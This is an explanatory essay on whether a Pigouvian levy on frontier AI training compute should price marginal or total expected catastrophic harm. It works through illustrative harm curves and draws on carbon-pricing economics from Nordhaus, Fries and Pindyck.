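# Should a levy on frontier AI training charge marginal or total expected harm?

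## The levy in question and the prices it could charge

A levy on frontier AI training would tax the computation that companies use to build the most capable artificial intelligence models. The reason for it is that the companies do not bear the full risk of training them. If a powerful model escapes its developer's control, or helps someone make a biological weapon, most of the losses fall on people who had no part in the decision to train it. Economists' standard remedy for such harms is to tax the activity that causes them. The right rate is less obvious when the harm is a small chance of an enormous loss. The tax on each unit of computation could equal the total expected harm from the catastrophe, or only the expected harm that the last unit adds.

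### Training runs and the unit of the tax

To train a model, a developer adjusts its numerical parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, until it does what the developer wants. A frontier training run is one large enough to produce a model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in existence. Almost all of the work is multiplication and addition. Each such operation is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the size of a run is the number of FLOP it uses. Chip speed, by contrast, is measured in FLOP per second.

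Outsiders can often estimate the count. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six FLOP per parameter per token, where a token is a word or part of one. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. The European Union's AI Act already sets a regulatory threshold at 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks AI development, lists the models above it.

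A tax authority would have better records than that. Developers run their models on graphics processing units (GPUs), and cloud companies log and bill the use of those chips by the hour. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) compares this use to carbon emissions at a smokestack, because both are physical quantities that an inspector can verify, whereas a model's capability is partly a matter of judgement. The tax authority would still have to choose what to count. The essay *Keep the Future Human* counts data preparation and fine-tuning (the later training that adapts a model to its tasks) along with the main run. That broad count is the safer base for a tax, since a narrow one would encourage developers to move work into the untaxed stages.

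### A cost that no market price includes

A developer pays for chips, electricity and staff, but not for the chance that its model causes a disaster. It can lose no more than it owns, so a company worth $1 trillion that causes a loss of $100 trillion can bear at most one percent of it. Economists call the rest an externality, an uncompensated cost to third parties that market prices do not reflect. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) counts catastrophic risk among the externalities of AI because firms keep the private gains from frontier development while the risk spreads across society and future generations. The paper also counts public fear and spending on precautions as a cost that arises even if nothing goes wrong. The definitions below cover only the catastrophe itself.

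A corrective levy, or Pigouvian tax, makes the payer take into account the costs it imposes on others. The idea goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou, who in 1920 used industrial smoke as an example of such a cost. The developer still decides how much to train, but for each extra FLOP it now pays the levy as well as the price of the computation. Faivre and Cen give the textbook rule that the rate of such a tax should approximate the marginal external cost, which is the harm that one more unit of the activity does to others.

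That rule conflicts with a strong intuition about fairness. If a year of frontier training costs the world $1 trillion in expectation, a tax that collects half of that seems to excuse developers from paying the other half. This raises the question of whether the rate per FLOP must cover the whole expected cost of catastrophe. The same question arises for a carbon tax. Its rate is usually based on the social cost of carbon, which is the damage done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide, and a tax at that rate need not raise as much as all climate damage and emission cuts cost. The answer depends partly on what the levy is for, because a tax can also fund regulators or compensate people, and the right rate for changing behaviour may raise too little or too much for those purposes. The question is still about design rather than existing law. The enacted and proposed AI taxes that Faivre and Cen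 describe range from taxes on data-centre electricity to taxes on company stock, but none has a rate based on catastrophe risk, and no government appears to have had such a levy in late 2026.

### Total, average, marginal and incremental harm

Write F for the number of FLOP that all frontier training uses in a year, p(F) for the probability that this training leads to a catastrophe, and L for the loss in dollars if it does. Expected harm is the probability multiplied by the loss:

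H(F) = p(F) × L

The harm curve describes how expected harm changes with compute while everything else, including the care developers take, stays the same. Expected harm is zero when there is no frontier training. Four quantities come from the curve.

- Total expected harm is H(F) itself, the expected harm of all frontier training taken together.
- Average expected harm is H(F) / F, the total divided by the number of FLOP.
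- Marginal expected harm is the slope of the curve, H′(F) = p′(F) × L when L is fixed. It is the expected harm that one more FLOP adds.
- Incremental expected harm belongs to a whole training run. For a run of f FLOP it is H(F) − H(F − f), the difference between the world with that run and the world without it, given what everyone else does.

Total and incremental harm are measured in dollars, while average and marginal harm are measured in dollars per FLOP, so only the latter two can serve directly as a tax rate. A levy at the average rate raises revenue equal to the total expected harm, since F × H(F) / F = H(F). The revenue from a levy at the marginal rate depends on the harm elasticity, which is the percentage rise in expected harm when compute rises by one percent. This elasticity equals marginal harm divided by average harm, so charging the marginal rate on every FLOP raises twice the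 total expected harm if the elasticity is 2 and half of it if the elasticity is one half.

### The worked example

Suppose that a year's frontier training uses 10^28 FLOP and carries a 1% chance of a $100 trillion loss, which is somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year. Total expected harm is then $1 trillion. These are round numbers chosen to show what each pricing rule does, not estimates. Nobody has measured the probability, and Faivre and Cen call the capability, probability and expected harm in this area "inherently speculative".

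A single FLOP is too small a unit to price in dollars, so the example uses blocks of 10^18 FLOP. The year's training contains ten billion blocks, so $1 trillion of expected harm averages $100 per block. The computation for a block costs only about $1.40, because a chip that rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second completes 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP in that hour. A levy at the average rate would therefore be about 72 times the price of the compute it applies to.

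The 1% figure fixes one point on the harm curve but not its slope. The first table assumes that expected harm rises with the square of compute (an elasticity of 2), so doubling compute quadruples expected harm.

| Compute (FLOP) | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected harm | Average, per 10^18 FLOP | Marginal, per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 × 10^27 | 0.0625% | $62.5 billion | $25 | $50 |
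| 10^28 | 1% | $1 trillion | $100 | $200 |
| 4 × 10^28 | 16% | $16 trillion | $400 | $800 |

In the second table, expected harm rises with the square root of compute, so quadrupling compute doubles the expected harm. The elasticity of harm with respect to compute is one half.

| Compute (FLOP) | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected harm | Average, per 10^18 FLOP | Marginal, per 10^18 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
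| 2.5 × 10^27 | 0.5% | $500 billion | $200 | $100 |
| 10^28 | 1% | $1 trillion | $100 | $50 |
| 4 × 10^28 | 2% | $2 trillion | $50 | $25 |

The middle rows describe the same year, with the same risk and the same total harm, but the last FLOP does $200 of harm per block on one curve and $50 on the other. When harm rises faster than compute, each new FLOP adds more harm than those before it, so marginal harm is above the average. When harm rises more slowly than compute, each new FLOP adds less, so marginal harm is below the average. The two are equal, here at $100 per block, only if harm rises exactly in proportion to compute, in which case choosing between them would not change the levy.

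Exhaust fumes are close to the proportional case, since a thousand motorists do about a thousand times the harm of one. A commenter on *Data Taxation*, a forum proposal to slow AI progress by taxing training data, makes this comparison and doubts that training runs behave the same way. The commenter says the first company to train a new generation of model advances the frontier and adds a large risk, while those that follow with similar models add less. If this claim about incremental harm is right, two runs with identical FLOP counts can differ widely in the harm they add, which a curve in F alone cannot show.

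If a run is small relative to the year's total compute and of the same kind as the other runs, its incremental harm is close to the marginal rate multiplied by its size. For example, a run of 10^27 FLOP is a tenth of the year's compute. On the steep curve, removing it lowers total expected harm from $1 trillion to $810 billion, so the run adds $190 billion, or $190 per 10^18 FLOP, compared with a marginal rate of $200. On the flattening curve, it adds about $51 billion, or $51 per 10^18 FLOP, compared with a marginal rate of $50.

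All of these rates are calculated as if compute's spillovers were purely harmful, and some economists would object. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, accepts that a tax should equal marginal external cost but argues that compute plausibly has external benefits. For instance, chip makers learn by producing, and later buyers get cheaper chips without paying for that learning. An activity whose spillovers are good on balance calls for a subsidy. The objection has force against a compute tax not aimed at a particular harm. In the example, though, the benefits would have to reach $50 per 10^18 FLOP on the flattening curve, about 36 times what the compute costs, and $200 on the steep one to bring the corrective rate down to zero. A reader who thinks the chance of catastrophe is a thousandth of the 1% assumed here could reasonably side with Albrecht.

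### How the figures compare with current hardware

The assumed speed fits the H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts commonly use as a unit of computing capacity. Its rated peak in 16-bit arithmetic is about 10^15 FLOP per second, and large training runs typically achieve around 40% of that. The price of $2 an hour is now low. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 by March 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports an index of actual transactions averaging $2.74 in mid-October 2026 and a median advertised rate of $3.53. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied price of $2.95 in late November.

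At $2.95 an hour, 10^18 FLOP cost about $2.05, which is 48% more than in the example, and the $100 average harm is 49 times the compute cost instead of 72. Newer chips do not currently lower the cost. EconoTimes puts the B200, a later Nvidia model, at $9.52 an hour. Its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic is a little over twice the H100's, so at the same 40% utilization, 10^18 FLOP cost about $2.90. Training in 8-bit arithmetic, which is roughly twice as fast on this hardware, would recover much of the difference.

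These prices may not last. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus of chips in the same weeks, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports that computing performance per dollar of chip spending has grown by 49% a year since 2023. If that growth continues, a levy fixed in dollars per FLOP would rise relative to the cost of hardware. This would change the example little, because the dispute over chip prices is about a dollar or so, while the shape of the harm curve alone moves the marginal rate between $50 and $200.

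The quantity of compute is also realistic. Performing 10^28 FLOP at the assumed speed takes nearly 800,000 H100s a full year. The median estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) imply that five leading developers used the equivalent of about 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving customers combined. Frontier training in the example would therefore use about an eighth of that capacity. The year's compute would cost about $14 billion, which is modest by current standards. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

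Individual runs are a sizeable fraction of the year's total, and they are growing. The largest run in Epoch AI's published summary, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, one twentieth of the example's total for the year. The forum post *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* puts the largest model of 2026 at about 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP and one in 2028 at 2 × 10^28. If that projection is right, a single run in 2028 will use twice the compute that the example assumes for all frontier developers combined in a year.

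## A carbon price at the margin and a carbon price that covers all costs

Economists have studied the choice between a marginal rate and a cost-covering one for much longer in carbon pricing than in AI. They usually recommend the marginal rate, known as the social cost of carbon, for each tonne of carbon dioxide (CO2). Christian Fries, a mathematician at the University of Munich, has calculated a price high enough to pay for all climate damage and all emission cuts, which is about ten times as high. Most of that gap seems to come from how the two calculations treat the distant future, so it is weaker evidence that marginal prices are too low than its size suggests.

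### How economists calculate the social cost of carbon

The calculation needs a model that links the economy to the climate, which economists call an integrated assessment model. The most widely used is DICE (Dynamic Integrated model of Climate and the Economy), which the Yale economist William Nordhaus first published in 1992. *Revisiting the social cost of carbon* (Nordhaus, 2017) describes the 2016 version, which works roughly as follows.

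1. Labour, capital and technology determine the world's output. Output determines emissions, minus the share that society pays to avoid.
2. Emissions add to the CO2 in the atmosphere, which warms the surface. The warming lags behind the emissions because the deep ocean takes up heat slowly.
3. Warming reduces output. A rise of 3°C costs 2.1% of world income and a rise of 6°C costs 8.5%, so damage grows with the square of the temperature change.
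4. People consume what is left after damage, abatement and investment, and the model converts each year's consumption into a measure of welfare.

To find the social cost of carbon, economists run the model once, add a tonne of CO2 in a chosen year and run it again. In Stanford University's *Stanford explainer*, the economist Lawrence Goulder describes the difference in damage between the two runs as the social cost of carbon. That difference is a stream of very small losses spread over centuries, and one more step turns it into a single figure:

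SCC(t) = (welfare lost through one more tonne in year t) / (welfare gained from one more dollar of consumption in year t)

The division converts a loss of welfare into dollars of the year of the emission. The result is the slope of a damage curve, the same kind of quantity as the marginal expected harm of a FLOP. In practice, modelers need to run the model only once, because the software that solves it also returns both slopes.

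Under the climate policies of the time, Nordhaus estimates a social cost of carbon of $31 per tonne in 2015, rising to about $103 in 2050 (in 2010 dollars). It rises partly because he models damage as a percentage of output, so a larger economy loses more.

### A price that pays for everything

*Social Cost of Carbon does not cover the social cost of carbon* (Fries, 2023) uses DICE-2016 to calculate the carbon price that would cover all costs. A longer paper, *Concepts from Mathematical Finance for Assessing and Achieving Intergenerationally Equitable Climate Mitigation* (Fries, 2023, revised 2025), adds a fund that collects the money and pays the costs. Other economists have also proposed average prices, including Robert Pindyck, whose version is based on the risk of extreme outcomes.

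C(t) is the cost of climate change in year t, meaning damage plus abatement cost, and E(t) is the number of tonnes emitted that year. N(t) is what one dollar in a safe bank account grows to by year t. Fries uses an interest rate of 1.5%, so N(t) = 1.015^t, and the cost in year t has a present value of C(t) / N(t).

Now suppose that emitters in year t pay K × N(t) per tonne. The price starts at K and rises by 1.5% a year, which makes it the same for every generation in present value. The revenue in year t is K × N(t) × E(t). Dividing by N(t) gives its present value, and the interest cancels, leaving K × E(t). Summed over all years, the revenue is worth K times total emissions. It covers the costs when

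K × Σ E(t) = Σ C(t) / N(t)

and solving for K gives

K = [Σ C(t) / N(t)] / Σ E(t)

The carbon price that covers all costs, which Fries calls the implied CO2 price, is discounted damage and abatement cost divided by total emissions. The idea comes from interest-rate swaps, in which two parties exchange a fixed payment for a varying one and look for the fixed rate that makes the exchange fair. The climate version exchanges a carbon price for the varying costs of climate change. The sums cover 500 years, by which time emissions and discounted costs are negligible in the model.

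On the emission path that DICE treats as optimal, discounted costs come to $1,637 trillion and emissions to 3,379 billion tonnes. Dividing costs by emissions gives $484 per tonne, which Fries rounds to $500. Damage accounts for $437 of the $484 and abatement for $47.

The social cost of carbon changes from year to year, so Fries also converts it into a price of the same form, one that starts at K and rises by 1.5% a year. In Fries's version of the model, the social cost of carbon is $27 in 2015. It then rises faster than 1.5% a year, so the converted price has to start higher, at about $45, to raise the same discounted revenue as charging each year's social cost. Multiplying the more exact figure of $46 by 3,379 billion tonnes gives revenue of $155 trillion. That covers less than a tenth of the $1,637 trillion in costs, and Fries points out that society bears the rest regardless of who emitted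 what.

### Why curvature cannot explain the gap

The implied price is an average, and the social cost of carbon is a marginal price. Damage in DICE grows with the square of warming, so if warming rose in proportion to emissions, the last tonne would do twice as much damage as the average one, as on the steep harm curve for AI training. The shape of the damage curve would therefore make the social cost of carbon higher than the implied price, so it can't explain why the social cost of carbon is lower.

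Other parts of the model weaken this effect. The heat that CO2 traps rises with the logarithm of its concentration, so each tonne adds a little less warming than the one before. The two tendencies nearly cancel in the 2016 version. Nordhaus finds a social cost of carbon in 2015 of $31.20 under existing policy and $30.70 on the optimal path, and says the difference is small because marginal damage changes little between them. *Policies, projections, and the social cost of carbon* (Barrage and Nordhaus, 2024) describes the 2023 version, in which the marginal damage curve is visibly steeper. The figures for 2020 are $66 under existing policy and $50 on the optimal path.

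Curvature alone would put the marginal price at a tenth of the average only if the elasticity of costs with respect to emissions were about one tenth. Doubling emissions would then raise the cost of climate change by 7%, far less than it does in DICE.

### Past emissions and abatement

Part of the gap comes from past emissions. The CO2 already in the air will keep doing damage even if emissions stop tomorrow, and the implied price divides the cost of that damage among future emitters. To exclude this cost, Fries runs the model with complete abatement from the first year. Any damage in that run must come from past emissions, and subtracting it lowers the implied price from about $500 to about $350.

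The $350 still includes $47 of abatement cost, which the social cost of carbon excludes by definition. Subtracting it leaves roughly $300 per tonne for damage from future emissions. This is the proper counterpart of average harm, and it is still six to seven times the $45.

### A dollar of damage in two hundred years

Discounting probably explains the remaining difference. This is an inference from the two formulas and the results of Fries's model runs; Fries does not break the gap down this way.

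The implied price discounts all costs at 1.5% a year. In DICE, 1.5% is the pure rate of time preference, which measures how much less the model values a future generation's welfare merely because it comes later. The social cost of carbon applies that rate as well, but it also takes into account that later generations are richer. An extra dollar matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so DICE gives a dollar lost by a rich generation less weight. *The social costs of aviation CO2 and contrail cirrus*, which uses the same rule, writes the resulting discount rate on money as

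r = ηg + δ

where δ is the pure rate of time preference, g is the growth rate of consumption per person, and η measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people grow richer. Nordhaus (2016), in *Projections and Uncertainties About Climate Change*, sets δ at 1.5% and η at 1.45. With growth of about 2% a year, the discount rate on money is 1.5% + 1.45 × 2% = 4.4%. Nordhaus puts the average up to 2100 at 4¼%.

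The difference between 1.5% and 4% may look modest, but it compounds.

| Years until the damage | Present value of $1 at 1.5% | Present value of $1 at 4% | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 86 cents | 68 cents | 1.3 |
| 50 | 47 cents | 14 cents | 3.4 |
| 100 | 23 cents | 2 cents | 11 |
| 200 | 5 cents | 0.04 cents | 130 |

The last row is somewhat exaggerated, because growth slows in DICE and the discount rate falls with it. If the rate were 4% for the first century and 3% for the second, a dollar of damage 200 years away would be worth about 0.1 cents, still only a fiftieth of its value at 1.5%.

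Distant damage makes up a large part of the implied price. Fries finds that a price of about $225 per tonne would cover the costs if they were counted for 150 years instead of 500. Even if all 3,379 billion tonnes fell within that period, this price would raise only $760 trillion. More than half of the $1,637 trillion must therefore arise after year 150, and a 4% discount rate would reduce that part to almost nothing.

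Fries's first paper gives nearly the same explanation for a different result. It treats a little extra abatement as an investment that costs money now and avoids damage later, and it finds an annual return of about 4% in the first ten years. The model's discount rate is 1.5%, so society could seemingly profit by borrowing at that rate to abate more. Fries attributes the gap to the fact that DICE balances changes in welfare rather than changes in cost. The same feature makes the social cost of carbon small next to a sum of costs discounted at 1.5%.

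### A check with two emission paths

Fries also models a slower path, on which abatement rises in a straight line and reaches 100% after 150 years. Emissions on that path total 4,568 billion tonnes, 35% more than on the optimal path, and damage accounts for $395 per tonne. Multiplying tonnes by damage per tonne gives discounted damage of about $1,804 trillion on the slower path and $1,477 trillion on the optimal one. The slower path has 1,189 billion more tonnes of emissions and about $328 trillion more damage, or roughly $275 for each extra tonne.

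Like the social cost of carbon, this $275 is the damage that extra emissions add, but with costs discounted at 1.5%. On the same two paths, the constant equivalent of the social cost of carbon is $46 and $48. The comparison is rough, because a trillion tonnes is a large change and the timing of the extra emissions affects the result. It still separates the causes of the gap fairly well.

| What the price includes | Dollars per tonne |
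|---|---|
| All damage and abatement cost, at 1.5% | 484 |
| The same without damage from past emissions | about 350 |
| The same without abatement cost either | about 300 |
| Damage per extra tonne between the two paths, at 1.5% | about 275 |
| Constant equivalent of the social cost of carbon | about 45 |

The price drops sixfold from $275 to $45, though both figures measure added damage. All the steps above that one in the table together change the price by less than a factor of two. The smallest step in the table, from $300 to $275, replaces average damage with added damage.

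DICE-2023 gives similar results. Barrage and Nordhaus calculate the social cost of carbon for 2020 at several constant discount rates and obtain $49 at 4%, $176 at 2% and $485 at 1%. At 1.5% it would be about $290, compared with $50 under the model's standard discounting. The sixfold effect of the discount rate is not a coincidence, but the closeness of $290 to the 2016 version's $275 is partly a coincidence, because the two versions use different damage estimates and dollars from different years.

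Fries's tenfold gap is therefore no guide to the difference between marginal and average expected harm per FLOP of AI training. A catastrophe from a year's training runs would probably come within years or decades, and over ten years the choice between discount rates of 1.5% and 4% changes the present value of a loss by a factor of 1.3. Discounting would matter more if the loss included centuries of future welfare, as some philosophers think it should. But it would then change the marginal and average levy rates by the same factor, as long as the tax authority used one discount rate for both.

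### How widely estimates of the marginal price vary

Published estimates of the social cost of carbon differ greatly even though they all measure the same marginal quantity, as we would expect if discounting matters this much. *Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert et al., 2022) estimates $185 per tonne, with a 5–95% range of $44 to $413, using a near-term discount rate of 2%. That was 3.6 times the US government's figure of $51.

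*Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) collects 1,823 estimates of this cost from 147 studies. The mean for 2020 is $132, but the median is $39, because a minority of very high estimates pulls up the mean. Discounting explains about a quarter of the variation, more than any other factor. Moore and colleagues also surveyed the experts who had produced the estimates, and they thought the published values were too low, partly because of high discount rates. When the researchers reweighted the evidence to match the experts' views on models and discounting, the mean rose to $283, with a 5–95% range of $32 to $874.

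The largest collection of estimates is Tol's *Database for the meta-analysis of the social cost of carbon (v2026.1)*, with 14,884 estimates from 528 papers. Their mean is $411 per tonne of carbon, or about $112 per tonne of CO2, since a tonne of carbon forms 3.67 tonnes of CO2. The most common estimates are much lower, around $14 to $20 per tonne of CO2, while the 81 papers added in the latest version average about $171. In a regression, *Trends and biases in the social cost of carbon* finds that raising the pure rate of time preference by one percentage point lowers the estimate by $112 per tonne of carbon, or about $31 per tonne of CO2.

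A reasonable recent range is therefore about $30 to $900 per tonne, with the averages of the newer work between roughly $110 and $280. The upper part of that range includes Fries's $484, so a government can reach a carbon price of several hundred dollars without giving up the marginal rule. A marginal price at the upper end would not necessarily cover all costs, because the assumptions that raise the social cost of carbon, such as greater damage from each degree of warming, usually raise the total cost as well.

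### Why no carbon price covers the total cost in DICE

The $484 comes from dividing costs by emissions after the model has computed its emission path, so no emitter in the calculation pays that price. If emitters did pay it, they would emit less, and Fries's longer paper examines that case.

Fries adds a fund to DICE. The fund starts empty, earns 1.5% interest and receives a carbon price on every tonne, which is fixed except that it rises with interest. It pays for damage and abatement as they occur, and if the money runs out, the generation alive at the time bears the remaining cost. For each carbon price, Fries recomputes the model's optimal path and then calculates the price that would have covered the costs of that path. A price works if the two figures are equal, but in DICE the price needed is always higher than the price charged.

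In the model, each increase in the carbon price cuts emissions further, and avoided emissions bring no money into the fund. Costs fall more slowly than emissions because past emissions continue to cause damage and abatement becomes more expensive. If emissions reached zero, the fund would have no income but would still have to pay for abatement and the damage from past emissions.

This is a numerical result from DICE, not a general theorem. It depends on how strongly emissions respond to the price and on how much of the cost remains once emissions are gone. If emitters hardly responded, emissions would stay near 3,379 billion tonnes and a price near $484 would raise the money. DICE's assumptions about the response are also optimistic. The model has a single planner instead of many firms and governments, and Fries notes that its abatement jumps immediately from 3% to above 50%, which is unrealistic.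 The results stay qualitatively the same when there is a limit on how quickly abatement can rise.

A carbon price can cover the damage that future emissions cause. Fries finds that about $250 per tonne is enough. This works because the revenue and the damage both shrink as emissions fall, and both would be zero if emissions were zero. Abatement costs and the damage from past emissions need another source of money.

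That source could be a general income tax. In the model, a fund that receives 2.4% of world GDP every year covers all damage and abatement costs, including damage from past emissions, because emissions cuts don't shrink GDP the way they shrink carbon price revenue. The share needed hardly changes for discount rates up to 2.5%, but it rises to 4.6% of GDP at a discount rate of 4%, because abatement then happens later and more damage builds up.

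The GDP-financed fund also shows why a carbon price falls behind total costs. The fund can only pay for damage and abatement, so abatement in the model is much faster than before. Emissions fall by 53%, to 1,602 billion tonnes, but discounted costs fall by only 26%, to $1,212 trillion. The price per remaining tonne needed to cover those costs therefore rises from $484 to $756.

### Making the polluter pay, or changing what the polluter does

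Fries describes the implied price as the fair price under a strict polluter-pays principle, which holds that whoever emits should bear the costs of emissions. Under a price of $45, other people bear more than nine tenths of those costs. This complaint is accurate as accounting, and it has some moral force because those other people include generations who had no say in the decision.

The $484 price also has problems as a measure of what polluters owe, though. Under it, people who emit in 2050 pay for coal that others burned in 1950, which is hard to reconcile with the polluter-pays principle. The $350 version is meant to correct this. Both versions also include the cost of abatement, but a steel company that switches to a cleaner process usually pays for the switch itself. Collecting that cost again from companies that still emit makes sense only if a fund reimburses the company that switched,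 as Fries's fund does.

A government that set its carbon price at the implied price would also, oddly, charge less per tonne if it delayed. On the slower path, the world emits 35% more but total costs are only 17% higher, so the implied price falls from $484 to $418 per tonne. The constant equivalent of the social cost of carbon rises slightly, from $46 to $48.

Economists who favour the social cost of carbon would agree that it does not cover all the costs, because they never meant it to. In the Stanford interview, Goulder says that a carbon price set at this level makes businesses and households take the social cost into account when they decide what to produce and consume. The case for a marginal price rests on changing those decisions, not on raising revenue. For the same reason, the figure should not be used to value anything larger than a marginal change. *Social Cost of Carbon* (2020),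 an analysis of DICE, recommends valuing controlled emissions at the model's optimal marginal abatement cost and stresses that even this figure holds only for incremental quantities. Multiplying $45 by the number of tonnes the world will emit gives the revenue from a tax, not an estimate of total climate damage.

Fries and the economists therefore disagree less than the title of Fries's first paper suggests. Both accept that the social cost of carbon is a marginal price, and Fries presents the implied price as a description of costs, calculated after the fact. The more consequential disagreement is over the discount rate. Nordhaus chooses parameters that match actual returns on capital, while the British government's *Stern Review* of 2006 used a very low rate on ethical grounds. With the review's discounting, DICE-2016 gives a social cost of carbon of $197 in 2015 instead of $31. Someone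 who believes that society should discount climate damage at only 1.5%, however rich later generations become, has good reason to want a carbon price of around $275, even if the revenue paid for none of the damage.

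## Carbon prices built around the catastrophic tail

In DICE, damage rises smoothly with temperature. A levy on AI training would have to price a small chance of an enormous loss, and some economists think carbon prices should start from that kind of risk too. In *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2018), Pindyck calculates the value of ruling out the worst climate outcomes and divides it by the emission cuts needed to do so. In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), Weitzman shows that under certain assumptions the expected loss from such outcomes has no upper limit, so no tax could collect it. The marginal price can still be finite, but only if the last tonne adds little to the most extreme part of the risk.

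### The value of ruling out a disaster

Integrated assessment models give little information about disasters, because there is hardly any evidence on how much output the world would lose at very high temperatures. Pindyck therefore leaves the climate out of the calculation and asks experts how likely various losses of GDP are, and how far emissions would have to fall to rule out the largest ones. The price per tonne is

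average social cost of carbon = (present value of the GDP saved) / (present value of the emission cuts)

The paper illustrates this with a hypothetical expert who has these beliefs about how much climate change will lower world GDP in 50 years if governments do nothing more about it.

| Loss of GDP | 0% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 25% | 50% | 10% | 6% | 5% | 4% |

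The expected loss is 5.1% of GDP, which Pindyck rounds to 5%. Suppose that emission cuts could rule out the losses of 20% and 50%. Scaling up the other four probabilities to total 100% gives an expected loss of 2.3%. The cuts therefore save about 2.8% of GDP in year 50.

They save less before that and more afterwards. The loss starts at zero and approaches a ceiling, closing about 1% of the remaining distance each year, so it is roughly twice as large after 150 years as after 50. GDP grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. In the first year the cuts save only 0.035% of GDP, but the present value of all the savings is

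0.01 × 0.0279 / [(0.04 − 0.02) × (0.04 + 0.01 − 0.02) × (1 − e^(−0.5))] ≈ 1.18 years of GDP

where 0.0279 is the saving in year 50 before rounding.

Without new policies, emissions would grow by 2% a year. The expert thinks they must instead fall by 2% a year to rule out the two disasters. Discounted at the same 4%, the difference between the two paths is

(0.02 + 0.02) / [(0.04 − 0.02) × (0.04 + 0.02)] ≈ 33.3 years of current emissions

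In 2013, the year the example uses, world GDP was about $75 trillion and emissions were about 33 billion tonnes. The benefit is then $89 trillion for cuts of 1.10 trillion tonnes, or $81 per tonne.

Discounting tonnes makes sense because each tonne stands for the money someone spends to avoid it. If avoiding a tonne always costs the same amount, the present value of the total cost is that amount multiplied by the discounted number of tonnes. The $81 is therefore the break-even cost per tonne, so the programme as a whole is worth doing if the cuts cost less than that.

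Most of this value comes from the small chance of disaster. Pindyck also considers a larger programme that avoids all climate damage by cutting emissions 5% a year. He finds that it is worth $124 per tonne to the same expert, but only $55 to someone who rules out losses of 20% or more.

### Why the $81 would not cover all costs

Pindyck's price is the damage a programme avoids divided by the tonnes of emissions it prevents, whereas Fries's implied price spreads all costs over the tonnes the world still emits. In AI training, the counterpart to Pindyck's price would be the expected harm that a large block of compute adds, divided by the FLOP in that block.

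On the example's numbers, if emissions fall by 2% a year, the discounted total is 550 billion tonnes, and a constant tax of $81 per tonne raises about $45 trillion. The remaining climate damage has a present value of about $73 trillion, and someone also has to pay for the emissions cuts. If emissions keep growing, the tax raises about $134 trillion and the damage comes to $162 trillion, so the tax would have to be $98 per tonne to cover the damage.

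### What the experts answered

To find experts, Pindyck searched a database of academic publications for work on climate change from the previous ten years and kept the most cited tenth in each field and year. This produced email addresses for 6,833 authors, and he sent them a questionnaire in spring 2016. About 1,000 replied, but only about 9% of those contacted gave complete and coherent answers. Dropping outliers left 534 responses.

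Together, the answers imply a price of $209 to $295 per tonne, depending on the probability distribution that Pindyck fits to them. The paper's headline figure of $200 or more comes from this range and is about five times the US government's estimate at the time. The answers also imply a 26% chance that climate change will lower world GDP by a fifth or more within 50 years. For comparison, US GDP fell by a quarter in the Great Depression.

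| Group | Mean of individual prices | One thin-tailed distribution for the group | One fat-tailed distribution for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | $291 | $209 | $295 |
| Economists | $174 | $149 | $348 |
| Climate scientists | $316 | $200 | $270 |
| Respondents confident in their probabilities | not given | $108 | $138 |

Pindyck emphasises the gap in the first column, where the beliefs of climate scientists imply a price almost twice as high as those of economists. But when he fits a single fat-tailed distribution to all the answers in each group, the economists' beliefs imply the higher price.

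Confidence makes a more consistent difference. Respondents who rated their confidence in their probabilities at least 3 out of 5 gave lower chances of an extreme loss. Removing more outliers from this group further lowers the carbon price based on their answers, to between $67 and $86. Pindyck summarizes the trimmed sample's results as $80 to $100 and leaves readers to decide whose expertise counts.

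Of the 386 experts for whom Pindyck could calculate a separate price, 121 had a price below $100 and a few had one above $1,000. The calculation uses a 3% discount rate for everyone, so the spread comes from the experts' disagreement about how likely a disaster is.

The survey could also be biased in either direction. People with strong views may have been more willing to answer, and some may have exaggerated. Random errors in small probabilities tend to raise the average, since nobody can answer less than zero. But some respondents may have left out harm that markets do not record, even though they were instructed to include it. With so few usable replies, the survey is better evidence of how much experts disagree than of what a tonne of carbon dioxide costs.

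### An average as a guide to policy

Pindyck's case for an average is mostly practical. No expert can say what one extra tonne would do to the world economy, but many have a view on what it would take to avoid a disaster. The marginal figure also changes from year to year, and governments that struggle to agree on any carbon price are unlikely to agree on one that keeps changing.

The average is also less sensitive to the discount rate, as the same example shows.

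| Discount rate | Value of GDP saved | Discounted emission cuts | Price per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $712 trillion | 5.87 trillion tonnes | $121 |
| 3% | $267 trillion | 2.64 trillion tonnes | $101 |
| 4% | $89 trillion | 1.10 trillion tonnes | $81 |
| 6% | $26.7 trillion | 0.41 trillion tonnes | $65 |

Between the first row and the last, a higher discount rate shrinks the benefits by 96% and the discounted cuts by 93%, so the price falls by less than half. This limited sensitivity to the rate is an advantage, because much of the gap between Fries's price and the social cost of carbon seems to come from discounting. It relies on the assumption that avoiding a tonne costs the same in every year.

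Pindyck also argues, less convincingly, that the marginal figure gives the right tax only if current and future emissions follow the optimal path. But modelers can calculate marginal damage on any path, and in DICE-2016 the choice of path hardly matters.

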